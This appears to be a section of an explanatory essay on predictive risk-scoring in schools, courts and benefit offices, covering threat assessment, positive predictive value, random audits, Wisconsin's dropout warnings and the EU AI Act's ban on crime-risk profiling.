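The US Secret Service and the Department of Education studied 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000, looking for a profile of the typical attacker. Their 2002 report, *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative*, concluded that there was no accurate or useful profile. The 41 attackers differed widely in their families, grades and friendships. But in 81% of the attacks, at least one other person, usually a friend, classmate or sibling, had known what the attacker was thinking about or planning.

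The two agencies recommended *threat assessment*, which begins when someone reports a worrying statement or act. A team of school staff, often with a police officer and a mental health professional, then finds out whether the pupil has a grievance, a plan or access to a weapon. The team has to decide whether the pupil poses a threat rather than whether he has made one, because many pupils who make threats never intend to act on them, and some attackers never threaten anyone directly.

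This approach greatly raises the base rate among the people the school examines. In a hypothetical state with a million pupils, ten are planning an attack. People report eight of the ten, in line with the 81%, along with 2,000 harmless pupils. A team investigates each report and confirms 80% of the real threats and 4% of the others. The table compares this with a profile that has an AUC of 0.70 and flags 5% of harmless pupils.

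| How the school chooses pupils | Planners identified | Harmless pupils identified | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 2 | 50,000 | 0.004% |
| Report from someone who knows the pupil | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Report, then an assessment | 6 | 80 | 7% |

The figure of 2,000 is the weak point in this example. The Secret Service studied only attackers, so its findings suggest how many planners other people might notice, but not how many harmless pupils they would report. If they reported 50,000 harmless pupils, as many as the profile flags, a report would have a likelihood ratio of 16. That is still about four times the profile's ratio, but the teams would have far more cases than they could investigate carefully.

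Even in the bottom row, 93% of the pupils identified are harmless, so the response still has to be acceptable for a harmless pupil, such as regular meetings with a counsellor or a search for weapons at home with the parents' consent. The method also fails when nobody comes forward, and pupils may stop reporting friends if they expect the police to arrest them. Tennessee requires schools to report every threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little opportunity for the assessment, as the arrest of a 13-year-old girl over a joke showed.

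### Checking a random sample

An agency that investigates only flagged people can learn what share of its flags are correct (the PPV), but not how many cases it misses. It can estimate that number by also investigating a random sample of unflagged people.

Suppose a benefit office flags 2,000 of 100,000 claims and finds fraud in 400 of them, a PPV of 20%. It then checks a random sample of 1,000 of the other 98,000 claims and finds ten frauds. That 1% rate implies about 980 frauds among all the unflagged claims. The tool therefore catches 400 of roughly 1,380 frauds, a sensitivity of 29%. Its false positive rate is 1.6% and its likelihood ratio is about 18. Because the random sample contains only ten frauds, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 18% to 46%.

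A random sample also gives the office better data for its next model. It includes people no inspector would have suspected, so it can break the loop in which an agency keeps finding fraud where it already looks. The US Internal Revenue Service audits randomly chosen tax returns through its National Research Program. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to improve the scores used to select other returns for audit.

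Random checks work badly for very rare outcomes. If a random check of n people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. An office that checked 1,000 telephone claims to US Social Security and found no fraud could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.3%. When the agency checked all its telephone claims, it found a rate of highly suspicious claims more than 150 times lower than 0.3%.

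Random checks also burden people who have given no cause for suspicion. In the example, 990 honest claimants would go through one. The office can reduce this burden by using records it already holds and by continuing payments during the check. Amsterdam similarly had experts re-examine flagged applications without consequences for the applicants.

To test a prediction, the agency would have to leave people alone and wait to see what they do. A court can't release randomly chosen defendants whom it believes to be dangerous, but it can learn from cases where judges disagree, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. It could also randomise release among borderline defendants, for whom nobody can say with confidence which decision is right.

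### Telling officials how often the flag is right

Pollanen proposes that any risk report a court uses for detention state its uncertainty in plain language. Studies of pretrial tools usually report the AUC and rarely the PPV at the threshold courts apply, so a judge who reads "high risk" may think an arrest is almost certain. For his typical case, with a PPV of 11%, the report could state that about one in nine people with this flag will be arrested for a violent felony before trial.

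This would cost almost nothing, and it would give defence lawyers a number they could use to challenge the flag. The figure has to be calculated for the court's own district and the threshold in use. It should include a margin of error, since a small district may have only a few violent arrests a year.

Officials may ignore a stated probability, though. In Grimon and Mills's trial, as in Douglas County, the screen showed the probability that a child would enter foster care, but the workers talked only about the score. A court that wants judges to use the probability should probably remove the label "high risk" rather than print both.

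### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Better flags and better information about them help only if identifying people is the hard part. Wisconsin's experience with its Dropout Early Warning System suggests that sometimes it isn't. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time. School staff could look up the results.

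Wisconsin's predictions of which pupils would graduate on time were fairly good. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk. The high-risk label was therefore wrong about seven pupils in ten, but pupils who received it failed to graduate on time at three times the state's usual rate of about 10%.

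To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the threshold for the high-risk label. The two groups had almost the same predicted risk, so if the labelled pupils did better, the label was probably the reason. The researchers estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a margin of error from −2% to 12%, so the warnings may have done some good or none.

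One likely reason is that no one had decided what a school should do after a warning. The department recommended that schools look first at high-risk pupils, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave no set guidance on how to act on the scores and collected no systematic data on what schools did. Other states have had similar results. In a federal trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence in the first year but had no measurable effect on suspensions or low grades.

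Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. Wisconsin's school districts are highly segregated by income and race, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within any one school, a pupil's race, gender and test scores do little to predict whether they will graduate. A model that used only facts about schools and districts was slightly less accurate than one that also used individual records. But the researchers argue that it would choose an equally suitable group to help, provided the help works for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate.

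The state could therefore send money and staff to struggling schools without scoring any child. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Pupils would also avoid a label that might lower their teachers' expectations.

Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying this solution to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. The solution also requires a response that does no harm to people who don't need it, which allows a state to tutor every pupil in a poor district but rules out detaining everyone in a district with a high crime rate.

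### The general case against predicting individuals

Wisconsin's system is one of many in which an agency predicts a person's future and bases a decision on the prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that when the prediction comes from machine learning, people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight systems in detail, including COMPAS, a child welfare tool, a hiring platform and Facebook's suicide predictions.

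They raised seven objections and found full or partial evidence for each in all eight systems. Several are now familiar: the data measure something other than the real outcome, social outcomes are hard to predict, groups with different base rates have different error rates, and people struggle to contest a decision.

An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because the decision itself can change the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail for someone who seems likely to reoffend can make them more likely to do so. A model trained on past cases can't be used to detect this effect, since it predicts what will happen, not how an intervention would change it.

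An agency may also use a tool in a place unlike those that supplied its data. Wang and colleagues report that violent reoffending in some districts using the Public Safety Assessment is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool. The same flag would be right far less often in those districts, but it would look the same to the judge.

People also change their behaviour once they know what the tool measures. On the COMPAS questionnaire, defendants state whether they agree that some people need a beating to send them a message. A defendant who knows how the answers are scored can easily choose one that lowers his risk score, so the score is less informative about defendants who are better advised.

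Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues marked many of their findings as partial, often because the developer had published little. In their summary, they also blame an algorithm for wrongly accusing 30,000 Dutch parents of fraud, although that model selected only about 8,400 applications. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they drop the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" and argue instead that such systems fail on their own terms.

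Defenders of prediction reply that the alternatives are no better. Johnson and Zhang, whose paper Wang and colleagues discuss, point out that traditional eligibility rules are crude, shaped by lobbying and rarely tested. Kleinberg and colleagues argued in an earlier paper that many decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs to know only whether it will rain, because carrying one won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real policy problem this simple. Detaining a man, visiting a family or calling a patient is meant to change the predicted outcome.

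Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains why statistical rules so often beat human judgement. Anyone who has only the records must treat people with identical records alike, and the prediction with the best average score for such a group depends only on how often its members have the outcome. If the future resembles the past, a rule that counts past outcomes will therefore be very hard to beat on average. A person can do better only by noticing something outside the record. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten, but someone who knows he broke his leg this week can predict that he won't go.

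The evidence fits this argument. Recht cites a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons, in which statistical methods were clearly better in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. He also points out that the sociologist Ernest Burgess developed one of the first such tools in the 1920s because he hoped to make parole fairer and more generous. Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois by adding up 21 facts about each one. Of the 68 men with the best scores, only one reoffended.

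Recht has reservations about these systems too, since he thinks they erode expertise and take over decisions that need discretion. His argument is about who predicts best when success means being right on average. It doesn't settle whether the agency should act on the prediction, which is Wang and colleagues' main complaint. If the best available rule has a PPV of 4%, the fact that a judge would be less accurate doesn't justify jailing people because the rule flagged them.

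The dispute is therefore largely about who must produce the evidence. At present, outsiders usually have to show that a system does harm, often without access to its data. Wang and colleagues would make developers answer 27 questions before deploying one. They accept that systems that offer opportunities need less justification than those that impose burdens, and that little is at stake when a travel agency predicts who wants a holiday. By that standard, developers should provide evidence such as a trial like Grimon and Mills's, but very few have.

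### The EU's ban and Amnesty's proposal

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

The ban does not apply to a system that helps a person assess whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Act's preamble adds that companies may still analyse suspicious transactions for financial fraud, and customs officers may use known trafficking routes to predict where they will find drugs.

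The ban follows the same logic as threat assessment. Police who start from a threat or a suspicious payment work with a much higher base rate than police who start from someone's age, address and debts. But the law regulates the type of evidence and sets no limit on errors. A very accurate profile would be illegal, while a tool that combined a profile with one weak but verifiable fact might be allowed even if nearly all its flags were wrong. The ban applies to predictions based "solely" on a profile, and courts have yet to settle how much other evidence is enough to avoid it. It covers only predictions of crime, not of suicide or school dropout.

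The Act classes many other risk tools as "high-risk", including those that help decide who receives public benefits and those that police use to assess possible offenders without relying solely on profiling. Their makers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, allow for human oversight and declare how accurate the tools are. The Act doesn't specify PPV as the measure of accuracy, so a maker could comply by publishing an AUC.

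These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products such as machinery, so most tools that score people fall under the earlier one.

Amnesty International wants to go further and ban AI risk-profiling systems. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that the organisation considers them discriminatory and warns that their misleading results may violate international human rights law.

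The strongest support for a ban comes from agencies that tried to make their systems fair. Amsterdam spent years and about €500,000 on a fair model, tested it more openly than almost anyone else, and still couldn't say whether it discriminated. Agencies that test less are unlikely to do better. A ban is also easier to enforce than an accuracy requirement, because an inspector can find out whether a system exists much more easily than whether it works.

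One argument for regulating risk profiling rather than banning it is that officials will go on profiling people without software. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' own biases only because it was testing a model. A broad ban could also stop systems that help people. Depending on how the law defined risk profiling, the ban might cover REACH VET's calls to veterans and the scores that may have reduced injuries among children in Colorado. A narrower ban could apply only where a flag leads to detention, a penalty or the loss of a benefit, and leave agencies free to use scores to offer help.

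Regulation depends on enforcement, however. European agencies can keep using most of these tools until December 2027 without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, and until then the people they flag must rely on older laws on data protection and discrimination. Those laws eventually led to a €2.75 million fine in the Dutch benefits scandal, three years after the tax authority had removed nationality from its model.
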